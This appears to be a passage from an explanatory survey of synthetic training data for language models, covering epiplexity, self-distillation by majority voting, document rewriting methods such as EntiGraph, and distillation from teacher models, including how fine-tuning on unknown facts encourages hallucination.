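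Rule 15 gives each cell the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so 48 steps shift the row 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were low. Rule 30 produces patterns that look random. The networks made no progress on it, so it had the highest time-bounded entropy of the three and no epiplexity. Under rule 54, small patterns travel along the row and collide. The loss fell slowly and kept falling with more computation, so this rule had high epiplexity and moderate time-bounded entropy. All three generators are equally short and run for the same number of steps, so neither a generator's size nor the amount of computation it does determines how much a network can learn from its data.

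A learner may even have to acquire a skill that the generator lacks. In another experiment, a program drew sequences of 512 symbols from a table giving the probability that each of eight symbols follows another. The network received the sequences and part of the table. The generator only had to look up probabilities, while the network also had to infer the missing ones from the symbols so far. The network's final loss matched that of an ideal predictor that both looks up the known probabilities and infers the missing ones. Estimated epiplexity was higher with part of the table hidden than with all or none of it hidden. Learning such inferences can take a lot of computation. Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only four steps and hid up to five cells of the starting row, and the training computation needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells.

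Reordering data can also change what a network learns. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on records of human chess games in two formats. One listed the moves and then the final position of the board, and the other gave the final position first. By Shannon's measure the order makes no difference, because

$$H(\text{moves}) + H(\text{board}\mid\text{moves}) = H(\text{board}) + H(\text{moves}\mid\text{board})$$

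A real network can work out the board from the moves simply by applying them in order, but to reconstruct the moves from the board, it has to infer how the game might have gone. The board-first format gave a higher loss, and also higher estimated epiplexity once the networks had enough computation to learn more than surface statistics.

Finzi and colleagues then fine-tuned a network of each type on two new tasks, using 50,000 examples per task. The two networks did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but the board-first network was clearly more accurate at sorting positions into nine categories based on Stockfish's estimate of how far ahead one side was. This supports the idea that harder data can give a network more reusable knowledge, although only one of the two tasks benefited.

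### What epiplexity depends on

In *Financial Epiplexity*, Noguer i Alonso (2026) considers a simulator of financial crises. A learner that sees only the simulated prices may have to discover that falling prices force investors to sell, which pushes prices down further. If the learner also gets the simulator's code, the epiplexity of the prices "can collapse", because the best program no longer has to contain this pattern.

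The code only has this effect if the learner has time to run it. Finzi and colleagues tested a version of this with rule 54 over 64 steps. Some networks had to predict the final row directly, while others first wrote out every fourth row. With little computation, writing out the intermediate rows made the results worse. Past a certain threshold, it suddenly became the better method, and estimated epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because the networks had learned to apply the rule itself, which takes only a short program. In chess, everyone has the code for perfect play, but it is useless because no computer could finish running it. Epiplexity therefore depends on both the dataset and the observer. It also depends on the format of the data, and grouping the pixels of an image into larger units before training substantially increases the estimate.

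Finzi and colleagues stress that high epiplexity does not make data useful for a particular task. A network could learn a great deal about colliding patterns under rule 54 without learning any history. The loss-curve estimate also counts memorised facts as structure. If a network trains on a hundred copies of a directory with a million random ten-digit phone numbers and eventually memorises them all, the area under the curve includes at least 33 million bits for the numbers, which are useful only for looking up phone numbers.

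Two studies give some evidence that epiplexity predicts usefulness in practice. In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate language model on each of the five largest parts of the Pile, a text collection. Estimated epiplexity had a correlation of 0.88 with average accuracy on seven language tasks, but five data points are very few.

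Gu, Payani and Ellis (2026), in *PRECOCIAL*, compared 26 programs that generate streams of abstract symbols. They trained small networks on the streams and then fine-tuned them on Wikipedia text. Programs with higher epiplexity tended to give lower perplexity on the Wikipedia text, with a rank correlation of −0.64, while time-bounded entropy was almost unrelated to perplexity. One set of published generators had the lowest epiplexity, and a network trained first on its streams did worse than one trained only on Wikipedia, with a perplexity of 5.69 per byte against 5.60. Training first on a hand-written mixture of patterns, which contained no English words, lowered perplexity to 5.47.

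Most of the 26 programs came from searches in which a language model repeatedly rewrote a program and kept the versions that gave better results on the real task. The final programs from the three searches aimed at Wikipedia text averaged 5.28, but the real text helped to choose these programs, so the gain did not come from computation alone. In two of the three searches, an intermediate program had higher epiplexity than the final one, although the final programs did better on average. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that epiplexity separates broad types of program better than it ranks similar ones. The evidence is thin, since the averages were 5.28 and 5.30 and individual runs varied far more than the gap between them. The advantage over other training programs shrank as fine-tuning continued, so the streams mainly helped the networks learn faster.

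### Information that a given model can use

Epiplexity involves no particular task. A related measure does, and it dates from *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Its V-information is the amount that models of a given type, $\mathcal{V}$, can find out about a target $Y$ from an input $X$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid\varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y\mid X)$$

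The first term on the right is the lowest average surprisal at $Y$ that any model in $\mathcal{V}$ can achieve without the input, and the second is the lowest with the input. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, the result is ordinary mutual information. An enemy's encrypted messages have high mutual information with its plans, but an army that intercepts them can use almost none of that information until someone breaks the code.

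Suppose someone flips two fair coins, and the target is whether they match. The two results together determine the target, so the mutual information between them and the target is 1 bit. A linear classifier, which can only add up weighted inputs, does no better than guessing because neither coin alone gives any information about the match, so its V-information is zero. If a program replaces the two results with a single number, 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the classifier's V-information rises to 1 bit, while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

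*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* describes such gains in usable information as violating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, because the inequality still holds for mutual information, and V-information does not obey a similar one.

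Finzi and colleagues point out that V-information limits which models a learner may use but not the time needed to find the best one, a gap that epiplexity was meant to close. For example, a type of network might include a model that decrypts messages very well but that no realistic amount of training would produce. The messages would still count as usable under V-information.

A small experiment in *Restoring Task-Relevant Information in Synthetic Data* (2025) tested whether generated data can restore usable information. The experimenters scrambled the pixels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Convolutional networks look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, so scrambling left them with far less usable information about the categories. If the scramble is the same for every image, it can be undone, so the mutual information between image and category doesn't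 change. Another network then generated new images from the scrambled ones. Training a classifier on the new images restored part of the usable information and much of the lost performance. Making the classifier larger helped only when usable information was present.

Computation may not fully explain this. A network that learns to unscramble images by comparing them with the originals gets information about the right arrangement that a classifier given only scrambled images lacks.

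### Storing the results of a search

A language model trained on Stockfish's games has to predict each move without doing the search behind it. To the extent that it succeeds, its weights contain a shortcut to the result. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* describes this as amortising computation, by analogy with spreading a large cost over many years. Stockfish does the search once, and the model reuses what it learned from the result whenever a similar position comes up. According to the essay, this is one way to get a language model to play fairly good fast chess without any search.

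Amortising a computation works only if its results contain patterns that a much quicker calculation can detect. The final rows of rule 30 are also the results of a computation, but networks learned nothing from them. Even in chess, a model without search may fail when the best move depends on details its shortcuts miss.

In image augmentation, developers add flipped or cropped copies of their training images. Flipping a picture of a cat preserves its label, but flipping a "b" turns it into a "d", so the decision to flip images gives the model some information about which changes preserve the label. The essay therefore isn't quite right when it puts augmentation in the same category and argues that the copies add no information and only teach a model with limited compute what an ideal one would already have worked out.

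AlphaZero amortises its own search. In the version that Silver and colleagues describe, the network takes a position and outputs promising moves and an estimate of who is winning. A search uses these outputs to explore the position further, running 800 simulations per move during training. The search usually finds better moves than the network's first suggestions, so training adjusts the network to imitate the search and predict the game's result. The next search starts from better suggestions and finds better moves still. In chess, this cycle ran through 44 million games. The rules determined every result, so the network's errors did not simply build up as they do in a closed loop.

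This explains where the information in AlphaZero's network came from. An observer with unlimited time could derive almost everything in the network from the rules, but for one that cannot search the game to its end, the network contains many results that took thousands of processor-hours to produce. Finzi and colleagues did not measure the epiplexity of AlphaZero's games, however, so their explanation is an extrapolation from much smaller systems.

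### Voting without an answer key

A language model that answers a factual question cannot play the question out to see who wins, but it can spend more computation by answering several times and taking the majority answer. Suppose there are two possible answers, the model gives the right one with probability $p$, and its errors are independent. The majority of five answers is right with probability

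$$\sum_{j=3}^{5}\binom{5}{j}p^j(1-p)^{5-j}$$

With $p = 0.6$, the majority answer is right 68% of the time. Developers can then train the model to give the majority answer at the first attempt. If training works perfectly, the model's single answers will also be right 68% of the time, and a second and third round would raise this to 81% and 95%. With $p = 0.4$, the same procedure lowers the model's accuracy from 40% to 32%, then to 19% and 5%.

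Voting identifies the answer a model gives most often, without adding any facts. Training then makes the model give that answer even more often, much as sampling at a low temperature does. Without an answer key, a model that is right about 60% of the time can't be distinguished from one that is wrong about 60% of the time, because both split their answers about 60 to 40. Anyone using this procedure therefore has to assume, or know from another source, that the model is right more often than wrong.

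Average accuracy alone does not justify this assumption. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% of the time on the other half, which also averages 60%. A majority vote of five samples is right 99% of the time on the easier half but only 16% of the time on the harder half, so overall accuracy falls to 58%. Repeated samples come from the same weights, so if the model usually gives the same wrong answer to a question, extra votes make that answer more likely to win.

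Voting can work at lower accuracy when a question has many possible answers. For example, a model that solves a maths problem 40% of the time can still gain from voting if its wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer only has to be the most common one.

*AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* describes the training step as making a model as smart as an ensemble of copies of itself. Training a model on its own output in this way is a form of self-distillation. Huang, Block and colleagues also used self-distillation in their experiments, training a model on the answers of its own to which it assigned the highest probability.

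Su and colleagues tried an even simpler procedure, with no voting or selection. They had GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, generate text, then trained a copy of the model on that text. The copy became worse at predicting real writing, with perplexity rising from 24.7 to 26.6 on a reproduction of GPT-2's training data. But when they fine-tuned both models on seven tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, the copy averaged 76.0 and the original 73.9. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, because fine-tuning supplied labelled examples of each task, and training on generated text may have changed how well the network could use them.

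The improvement is less solid than the average suggests. About 1.8 of the 2.1 points came from a single task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, on which the original model's score varied widely between three runs. Su and colleagues also found that models trained on generated text did about as well as models trained on the same amount of additional real text, so some of the gain may come from further training on almost any text.

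They also trained the generator, rewarding it for text that increased the copy's estimated epiplexity, which in practice meant text that helped the copy predict everything generated so far. A generator rewarded only for predictable text repeated itself, and one rewarded for how much the copy learned from the latest batch alone drifted towards noise. The epiplexity reward avoided both problems without anyone checking the text. It also gave the highest average on GLUE, 76.7, but the other two rewards reached 75.9 and 76.3, and Su and colleagues consider these differences small compared with the variation between runs. When the generator and the learner started from random weights instead of GPT-2's, the procedure made essentially no difference to the GLUE score, so any benefit from the generated text depended on what GPT-2 had already learned from human writing.

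## Rewriting real documents into new training text

GPT-2 wrote its text without a source document. Developers more often give a generator a real document and ask for a new version, such as a summary, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The new text can contain facts that the generator never learned, because they come from the document. *Eating the Rainbow*, a primer from Datology, which sells this kind of data, describes a training set that paired more than 10 trillion generated tokens with 10 trillion tokens of web text.

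Learners usually train on the original documents as well as the rewritten ones, and they often do better than with the originals alone. The rewritten versions add no information about the world beyond what the rewriter contributes, so the improvement comes either from that added knowledge or from a new form that makes the old information easier to learn. Several experiments have tried to distinguish these explanations.

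### From source document to training text

Developers start by choosing source documents. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, mostly used web pages that a classifier had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value. That choice already brings in outside information, because the ratings are based on those of a much larger language model. It also leaves out any facts that appear only on low-rated pages.

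The rewriter then follows a prompt for each document. One prompt in that study includes the instruction "Rewrite the document as a comprehensive FAQ". The prompt reflects its writer's ideas about which forms of text are useful, and the rewriter adds its own information about the subject, whether correct or not. Details are lost at this step too. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), web documents average 1,243 tokens, while their Wikipedia-style versions average 708.

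Filtering removes broken or repetitive output. A filter adds information about what counts as good text, but it can also remove correct text that looks unusual. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) filtered only lightly, with simple rules.

Mixing the new text with the originals restores the details that the rewriter left out. When training an existing model further, developers usually also add some general text, a practice called replay, which helps keep the model from forgetting what it learned earlier.

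The learner then trains on the mixture by predicting the next word. Nothing marks which sentences come from the document and which the rewriter made up, so training makes both kinds more probable.

### Why restating a fact helps

Suppose a novel contains the sentence "The keeper of the Skerry Point lighthouse is Mara Voss". Next-word training makes her name more probable after a mention of the lighthouse. It does much less to make the lighthouse more probable after her name, because the loss only measures how well the model predicts each word from the words before it. Models trained on "A is B" often fail on questions that need "B is A", which Berglund and colleagues called the reversal curse in 2023. Adding a second version of the sentence that starts with Mara Voss trains the model to predict the lighthouse from her name.

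Related facts can also be far apart. If a later chapter mentions that a bank has bought the lighthouse, then the bank owns the place where Mara works, but this isn't written anywhere in the novel. A rewriter with the whole text in its prompt can make this consequence explicit, though it isn't a new fact.

Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, turn this idea into a small mathematical model. There are $V$ entities, such as people and places, and the source states a link from any one of them to any other with probability $\lambda/V$, so each entity has about $\lambda$ stated links. The learner knows only the links it has read. In each round, the rewriter picks a pair of entities at random. If a chain of stated links leads from the first to the second, it writes out a direct link from the first entity to every other entity in the chain. When there are many entities,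 the share of pairs that the learner knows rises towards

$$C_\lambda = (1-\rho)^2, \qquad \rho = e^{\lambda(\rho-1)}$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest solution between 0 and 1. With 100 entities and three stated links each, the source states only 3% of all possible links, but the limit is about 88%. With an average of 1.5 links each, the limit is about 34%. The share grows quickly at first, then more slowly, and finally levels off, since the rewriter can never link two entities that no chain of stated facts connects. The model probably exaggerates the benefit of rewriting, because it assumes that the learner never makes a connection by itself.

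### EntiGraph

Yang, Band and colleagues built a rewriting method called EntiGraph around this idea. A language model first lists the important people, places and concepts in a document. It then gets the document again with two or three items from the list, and writes about how they are related.

Yang, Band and colleagues tested their method on 265 articles and short books with 1.3 million tokens in total. The documents were obscure enough that GPT-4 correctly answered only 51.3% of four-choice questions about them from memory, compared with 86.1% when it had the text. GPT-4 rewrote them into 455 million tokens, about 350 for every original token. The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on the generated text, with some general text as replay.

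After training on the rewritten text, the model answered 56.2% of 4,609 questions correctly without access to the books, up from 39.5%. Each doubling of the rewritten text added roughly the same number of percentage points. The original model reached 60.4% when a search system fetched passages from the books for each question, so training gave about 80% of the improvement that search did. Combining training and search raised accuracy to 62.6%.

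Training on the original books alone made the model worse. Plain paraphrases improved accuracy much more slowly than EntiGraph did, but Yang, Band and colleagues stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens, so it is unknown how accurate the model would have become with more of them.

The difference does not seem to come from more varied wording. Yang (2026) measured how many short token sequences the generated text shares with its source in *Continually self-improving AI*, a doctoral thesis that extends this work. The four-token overlap was 3.7% for EntiGraph and 3.0% for the paraphrases. The paraphrases used new wording about as often, but the model that wrote them was not instructed to connect separate parts of a document.

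### New form or imported knowledge?

GPT-4 knows far more than Llama 3 8B, so it might have taught the smaller model things that were not in the books. Let $X$ be the facts that the learner should acquire, $D$ the documents, $L$ the learner before training, and $G$ the rewriter together with its prompt. The generated text $S$ depends only on $D$, $G$ and chance, so the data processing inequality gives

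$$I(X;D,L,S) \le I(X;D,L) + I(X;G\mid D,L)$$

The last term is the information about $X$ that the rewriter has but that is in neither the documents nor the learner. If it is zero, rewriting adds no information, and any improvement must come from a more usable form or from more training. Nobody can calculate this term for a real language model, but experimenters can choose a rewriter for which it should be small, and they can control for the amount of training by comparing against training on repeated originals.

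The trained model scored 56.2%, higher than GPT-4 had scored from memory, which suggests that knowledge imported from GPT-4 does not fully explain the result. Yang's thesis reports a more direct test, in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model about as capable as the learner, did the rewriting and produced 334 million tokens. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4's text at every dataset size, but it rose at the same rate with each doubling of the data and ended above GPT-4's score from memory.

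The rewriter was a newer version of Llama and, unlike the learner, had been trained to follow instructions, so the last term was probably not quite zero. In another comparison within the same test, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote both the EntiGraph text and the plain paraphrases, and accuracy again grew faster with EntiGraph. Since the model had the same knowledge in both cases, the difference must come from what it was prompted to write.

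### A rewriter trained on the learner's own documents

In *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generate new documents without using a stronger model as the rewriter. They first train a model on a fixed collection of web documents. They then find pairs of similar documents in the collection, such as a research paper and a program that implements its method, and train the model further to write one document of a pair given the other. This rewriter then writes new documents based on ones from the collection, without any instructions about form. A new learner trains from scratch on the real and generated documents together.

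Yang, Zhang and colleagues explain the approach by supposing that related documents share some underlying concept $c$. Writing a second document $d_2$ from a first one $d_1$ then means working out the concept and writing something else about it:

$$P(d_2\mid d_1) = \int P(d_2\mid c)\,P(c\mid d_1)\,dc$$

Ordinary training treats every document separately, so connecting related documents is never part of the objective. Yang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of the generated documents to a weakness of transformers, since a learner that connected related documents by itself would not need the generated ones.

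They compared three ways to train a model on the same total number of tokens. The first repeated the real documents 20 times. The second repeated them fewer times and used generated documents, each seen once, for the remaining tokens. The third had access to much more real text. The table shows average accuracy on six sets of questions. The figures for the larger model come from Yang's thesis.

| Learner and total training tokens | Real tokens available | Generated tokens | Accuracy with repetition | Gain from generated text | Gain from more real text |
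|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 10 billion | 75 billion | 47.7% | +2.3 | +5.5 |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 125 billion | 55.4% | +0.8 | +1.7 |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 50 billion | 250 billion | 58.3% | +1.3 | +2.3 |

Generated text therefore gave 42% to 58% of the benefit of more real text. The learner with more real text had 20 times as much of it in the first row, but about ten times as much in the other two, because the collection contained only 482 billion tokens.

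The results look weaker on plain text prediction. In the second row, generated text lowered perplexity on held-out web pages by only 0.02, from 4.51, while more real text lowered it by 0.12. Generated text helped more than additional real text on a few of the question sets, which suggests that differences of less than a point are partly noise.

The experiment rules out a stronger teacher and additional training as explanations for the gain, with two reservations. First, an outside model judged whether each pair of documents was similar, and these yes-or-no judgements added a little outside information. Second, the equal token counts leave out the computation needed to train the rewriter and generate the text, so the method gets more out of scarce documents but doesn't save computation.

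### How strong the rewriter must be

Niklaus and colleagues varied the rewriter's size from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, using Gemma 3 models. They trained each learner from scratch on 21 billion tokens, half rewritten and half original, and evaluated it with 12 tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning.

| Rewriter | 500M learner | 1.2B learner | 2.9B learner | 6.2B learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
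| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

The smallest rewriter was clearly too weak, but making the rewriter larger than 1 billion parameters brought no consistent gain. The scores for the 2.9B learner go up and down by more than a point, so the table cannot show small differences.

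Other studies found a somewhat higher threshold. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the company behind *Eating the Rainbow*, reports average scores of 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% with rewriters of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues found that rewriters larger than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better data. The task also matters. Niklaus and colleagues got better results from a 4B rewriter than from a 1B one (14.58 against 13.72) when they used a complicated prompt that asked the rewriter to plan before writing.

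The results suggest that the extra knowledge in larger rewriters is of little use for this task, but not that a 1B rewriter brings no knowledge of its own to a 6.2B learner. A model's size doesn't reliably indicate how much it knows, and Gemma 3 1B had already trained on far more text than the 21 billion tokens these learners saw.

The form of the new text made a larger difference. With the 1B rewriter, the 1.2B learner scored 13.1 using Wikipedia-style paraphrases, 14.5 using question-and-answer pages, 14.8 using tables and 15.3 using maths problems. It scored 11.8 using the source pages alone and 13.8 using the best existing web collection. Paraphrasing therefore improved on the source pages, but did not beat a better choice of real documents. Some of the advantage of the other formats may come from practice for the tests, which included school maths problems and questions about tables.

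### How much rewritten text to mix in

Kang and colleagues compared different mixtures of training data by training more than a thousand language models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model rewrote ordinary web pages, either as clear, well-organised prose or as questions and answers. It also wrote textbook chapters from keywords or outlines rather than full documents.

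Rewritten text alone was no better than the raw web pages. But when the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss as web text alone with a fifth to a tenth of the training. The best share of rewritten text was usually around 30%. Raising it to 67% made little difference for rewritten pages but a large difference for the textbook chapters. A model trained on one third textbooks overtook one trained only on web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a model trained on two thirds textbooks did worse than the web-only model.

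The best share also depends on how much real text there is to repeat, so a ratio from one study may not suit another project. In the three experiments with rewriters trained on the learner's own documents, generated text made up 37.5%, 12.5% and 25% of the training tokens. At 1 trillion tokens, the larger model could make use of twice as much generated text as the smaller one. By contrast, Kang and colleagues found larger models slightly less tolerant of a high share, but they varied model size with a fixed budget of 50 billion tokens and did not make the learner repeat a small collection.

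### What goes wrong

Rewriting introduces factual errors. In the study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, a real forum post about San Diego coffee houses complains that the staff at Café Lestat can't make a proper espresso, but a generated version calls the same staff "amazing". Automatic checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the generated documents in the smallest experiment, 8.7% in the second, and 6.5% with the 6B model, compared with 1.8% of real documents. The learners still improved, but tests of general knowledge would barely reflect a false claim about a café.

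A rewriter that must stick to its source makes fewer errors. Yang's thesis reports a check of 150 sentences from the EntiGraph text. About half were matters of interpretation, and the source supported 94.4% of the rest, with a 95% confidence interval from 88.9% to 98.6%. At that rate, about one sentence in 40 makes a factual claim that the source does not support. The researchers labelled the sentences themselves. The source books were fairly easy to follow, and Yang expects more errors with difficult material such as research papers.

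Rare details, such as a name that appears only once, are easily lost when a document is shortened because something has to be left out. Kang and colleagues found that models had higher loss on words that were common in the test texts but rare or missing in their training data. Raw web pages covered the widest range of words but did not give the lowest loss, so a good mixture depends on more than coverage.

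A uniform style can also do harm. Niklaus and colleagues found that varied output was more useful than output that consistently followed the requested format. Kang and colleagues got poor results from mixtures with many textbook chapters, which a single model wrote in a similar style. They see signs of model collapse in these results, but not in those from rewritten web pages.

Further versions also help less and less. Yang, Band and colleagues found that the value of new paraphrases fell quickly, and their mathematical model predicts that even EntiGraph will stop helping once it has written out every connection that the source supports. Repeating real documents has a similar limit. Yang, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that up to four passes over the same text were nearly as good as new text, but that after about 40 passes, more repetition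 helped little.

*Eating the Rainbow* claims that rewriting prevents model collapse because every version is based on a real document. That is plausible for a single round of rewriting, which is all these experiments tested. But rewritten pages can end up on the web, where a later project may collect them as source documents. Any detail the first rewriter dropped is then missing from every later version, unless someone has kept the original.

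## What a student learns from another model's output

In the rewriting experiments, anything the rewriter knew beyond its source document was a complication that the experimenters tried to rule out. In distillation it is the whole point. Developers train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so that the student gains something it lacks. Let $X$ be the subject, $T$ the teacher and $L$ the student before training. If the teacher's outputs $S$ depend only on the teacher and on chance, the data processing inequality gives

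$$I(X;S\mid L) \le I(X;T\mid L)$$

The right-hand side is the information about the subject that the teacher contains and the student lacks. It is zero if the two are the same model, as in the closed loop.

A teacher model can have information its student lacks because it trained on other documents, as GPT-4 had when it rewrote books for Llama 3, or because people corrected it. The answers in Alpaca came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model trained partly on human judgements of its answers. A student trained to imitate the Alpaca answers picks up some of those judgements without new raters.

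Or the teacher may have used more computation than the student, as Stockfish does in chess. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a 32-billion-parameter model on worked solutions from its much larger model, R1. The smaller model solved 72.6% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition on the first attempt. Another model of the same size, trained with a long run of reinforcement learning instead of R1's solutions, solved 47.0%.

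### Probabilities and sampled answers

A student can train on the tokens a teacher samples or on the probabilities the teacher samples them from. Asked for the capital of Australia, a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%. A single sample will usually be "Canberra". The probabilities also show that Sydney is a much more likely mistake than Melbourne. The student would need about 740 samples to estimate Sydney's probability with a standard error of one percentage point.

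Training on the teacher's probabilities minimises the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution and the student's. Training on an answer sampled from the teacher minimises the student's surprisal at that answer. Over many draws this averages to the same cross-entropy, but sampling adds noise. The noise matters a great deal in practice because almost every position in a long text is a new context, and the teacher draws only one token there.

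Hinton, Vinyals and Dean showed in 2015 how much information the small probabilities can contain. They distilled a classifier of handwritten digits without showing the student a single 3. The teacher gave a slightly higher probability of "3" to images of other digits that looked a little like a 3, and from these probabilities the student learned to recognise 98.6% of the 3s in a test set. It reached this accuracy only after the researchers raised its bias for "3", which was far too low because the training images included no 3s.

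### Gan and Liu's bound

Gan and Liu (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of Synthetic Data in LLM Post-Training*, tried to tie a student's success to the information it gets from the generator. They bound the gap between the student's average loss on the real task and its average loss on the synthetic data it trained on:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}] \le C\big(d(P,P_T)+d(P_T,P_S)\big)+\eta^{k/2}\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\big(B+H(e_M)+\delta-\Delta I\big)}$$

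The first part concerns mismatch. $P$ is the distribution of the real task, $P_T$ is the distribution of the generator's output in general, and $P_S$ is the distribution of the synthetic data after prompting and clean-up. The distance $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event, and $C$ is the largest possible loss.

The second part, which concerns overfitting, shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows. It also shrinks with each of the network's $k$ layers, since $\eta$ is below 1. The constant $\sigma$ reflects how much the loss varies, and $B$ measures how much the trained weights retain about the prompt and the generator. $H(e_M)$ is the entropy of whatever the generator contributes, and $\delta$ covers inefficiency in prompting and clean-up.

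The important term is the information gain, $\Delta I$, which Gan and Liu define as the entropy of the generator's output minus the mutual information between that output and the part of it that comes from the prompt. This is the uncertainty about the output that remains for someone who knows the prompt's part. Because $\Delta I$ enters with a minus sign, they conclude that a student generalises better when the generator adds more information.

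The formula does not fully support that claim. $\Delta I$ includes random typos as well as facts, since neither can be predicted from the prompt. Gan and Liu also assume that the output is the sum of a prompt part and a generator part. Under that assumption, $\Delta I$ cannot exceed $H(e_M)$, which enters the bound with a plus sign. A generator that contributes more raises both terms, and they can cancel exactly. The bound falls when more of a fixed contribution gets into the data. A small gap also does not guarantee a good student, because a student that does equally badly on the synthetic data and the real task has no gap.

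The theorem also assumes independent examples, a well-behaved loss, and layers that each lose some information. Gan and Liu lacked the computing resources to test it on real language models, so they tested it on mixtures of bell curves instead. The task consisted of several curves. The real examples came from only some of them, while the generator covered all of them plus some irrelevant ones. Synthetic data helped more when the generator covered more curves missing from the real examples, and less when it covered more irrelevant ones. This fits the inequality at the start of this section, where the teacher's knowledge counts only if it is about the subject and the student lacks it.

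### Answers the student has no basis for

The bound does not depend on whether the student could have derived the teacher's answers from the information it has. Leo Gao raised this problem in a 2021 essay, *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated*. Behaviour cloning is training a model to reproduce what an expert did. Gao points out that an expert who has more information than the model will request information less often than the model should. A model that copies the expert also stops requesting information, so it has to guess what is missing and then act as confidently as the expert, who had that information. If the expert has less information than the model, the model learns to be less confident than its information justifies.

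John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, applied the argument to chatbots in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. In his account, a language model already holds many facts with varying confidence, and fine-tuning mostly teaches it a rule for turning them into answers. The model learns to make things up if the training answers include facts it does not hold, and to withhold facts it does hold if the training answers to those questions are "I don't know". Schulman noted that people who fine-tune small models on ChatGPT's answers run into the same problem.

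A small calculation shows where the pressure comes from. A student is asked for the birth year of a minor poet. It has narrowed the answer down to five years, each with a probability of 20%, and half the time it says that it doesn't know. The teacher knows the year and states it. The student's surprise at that answer is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{0.5\times 0.2} \approx 3.32 \text{ bits}$$

If the student only stops admitting ignorance, its surprise on each such question falls by one bit, to $\log_2(1/0.2)$, or 2.32 bits, even though it has learned nothing about poets. On poets that weren't in its training data, it used to be right 10% of the time and wrong 40%, and it said it didn't know the other 50%. Now it is right 20% of the time and wrong 80%.

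The student's probabilities may still be accurate, since each of the five years is right one time in five. But a user sees only one year, with no indication of the uncertainty.

### Tests with unknown facts

In their 2024 paper *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman and colleagues tested the argument. They took questions and answers built from Wikidata, a database of facts, and sorted them by how well a version of Google's PaLM 2 already knew them. They asked the model each question repeatedly, with different example questions in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never produced the right answer, even when they sampled its less likely answers. They then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts.

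The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it learned them, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly in proportion to the number it had learned. Stopping the training early avoided most of the damage, because at that point the model had fitted mainly the known facts. The best single training set contained facts that the model got right under some prompts and wrong under others, rather than the facts it knew best, perhaps because these taught it to rely on knowledge it held less firmly.

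Ghosal and colleagues found something similar in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, also from 2024. Fine-tuning on obscure facts gave accuracy 5 to 10% lower than fine-tuning on well-known ones, even though every fact was true and had appeared in the models' original training data. Facts that a model has learned only weakly can therefore cause the problem, even if they are true and not entirely new to it.

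In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the resulting models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's, but targeted tests showed that fine-tuning had closed little or none of the gap between the open models and ChatGPT on tasks that the imitation data didn't cover well. The models learned ChatGPT's confident style much faster than its knowledge.

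EntiGraph did teach a model the contents of books it hardly knew, but its training text repeated each fact many times, in many connections, before the model was asked any questions. A fine-tuning set usually contains a fact only once, as the answer to a question. The student then has little chance to store the fact properly, but it can easily learn to give an answer whenever it is asked a question.

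### Matching answers to the student

The argument favours training the student on answers it could have given from its own knowledge, and on admissions of ignorance where it could not. Katie Kang and colleagues tested the second part in 2024, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They found that a fine-tuned model's answers to unfamiliar questions resemble the answers it was trained to give to questions that were unfamiliar during fine-tuning. When they changed those training answers to "I don't know", the model gave the same answer to new unfamiliar questions.

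When a teacher model admits that it doesn't know something, it marks the limits of its own knowledge, which differ from the student's, so developers have to test the student directly. Meta's 2024 report on Llama 3 describes one way to do this. The developers took passages from the original training data, had a model write questions about them, and sampled the student's answers several times. They then used the model again to compare the answers with the passage. Where the student's answers were consistently informative but wrong, the developers generated a refusal and trained the student on that instead.

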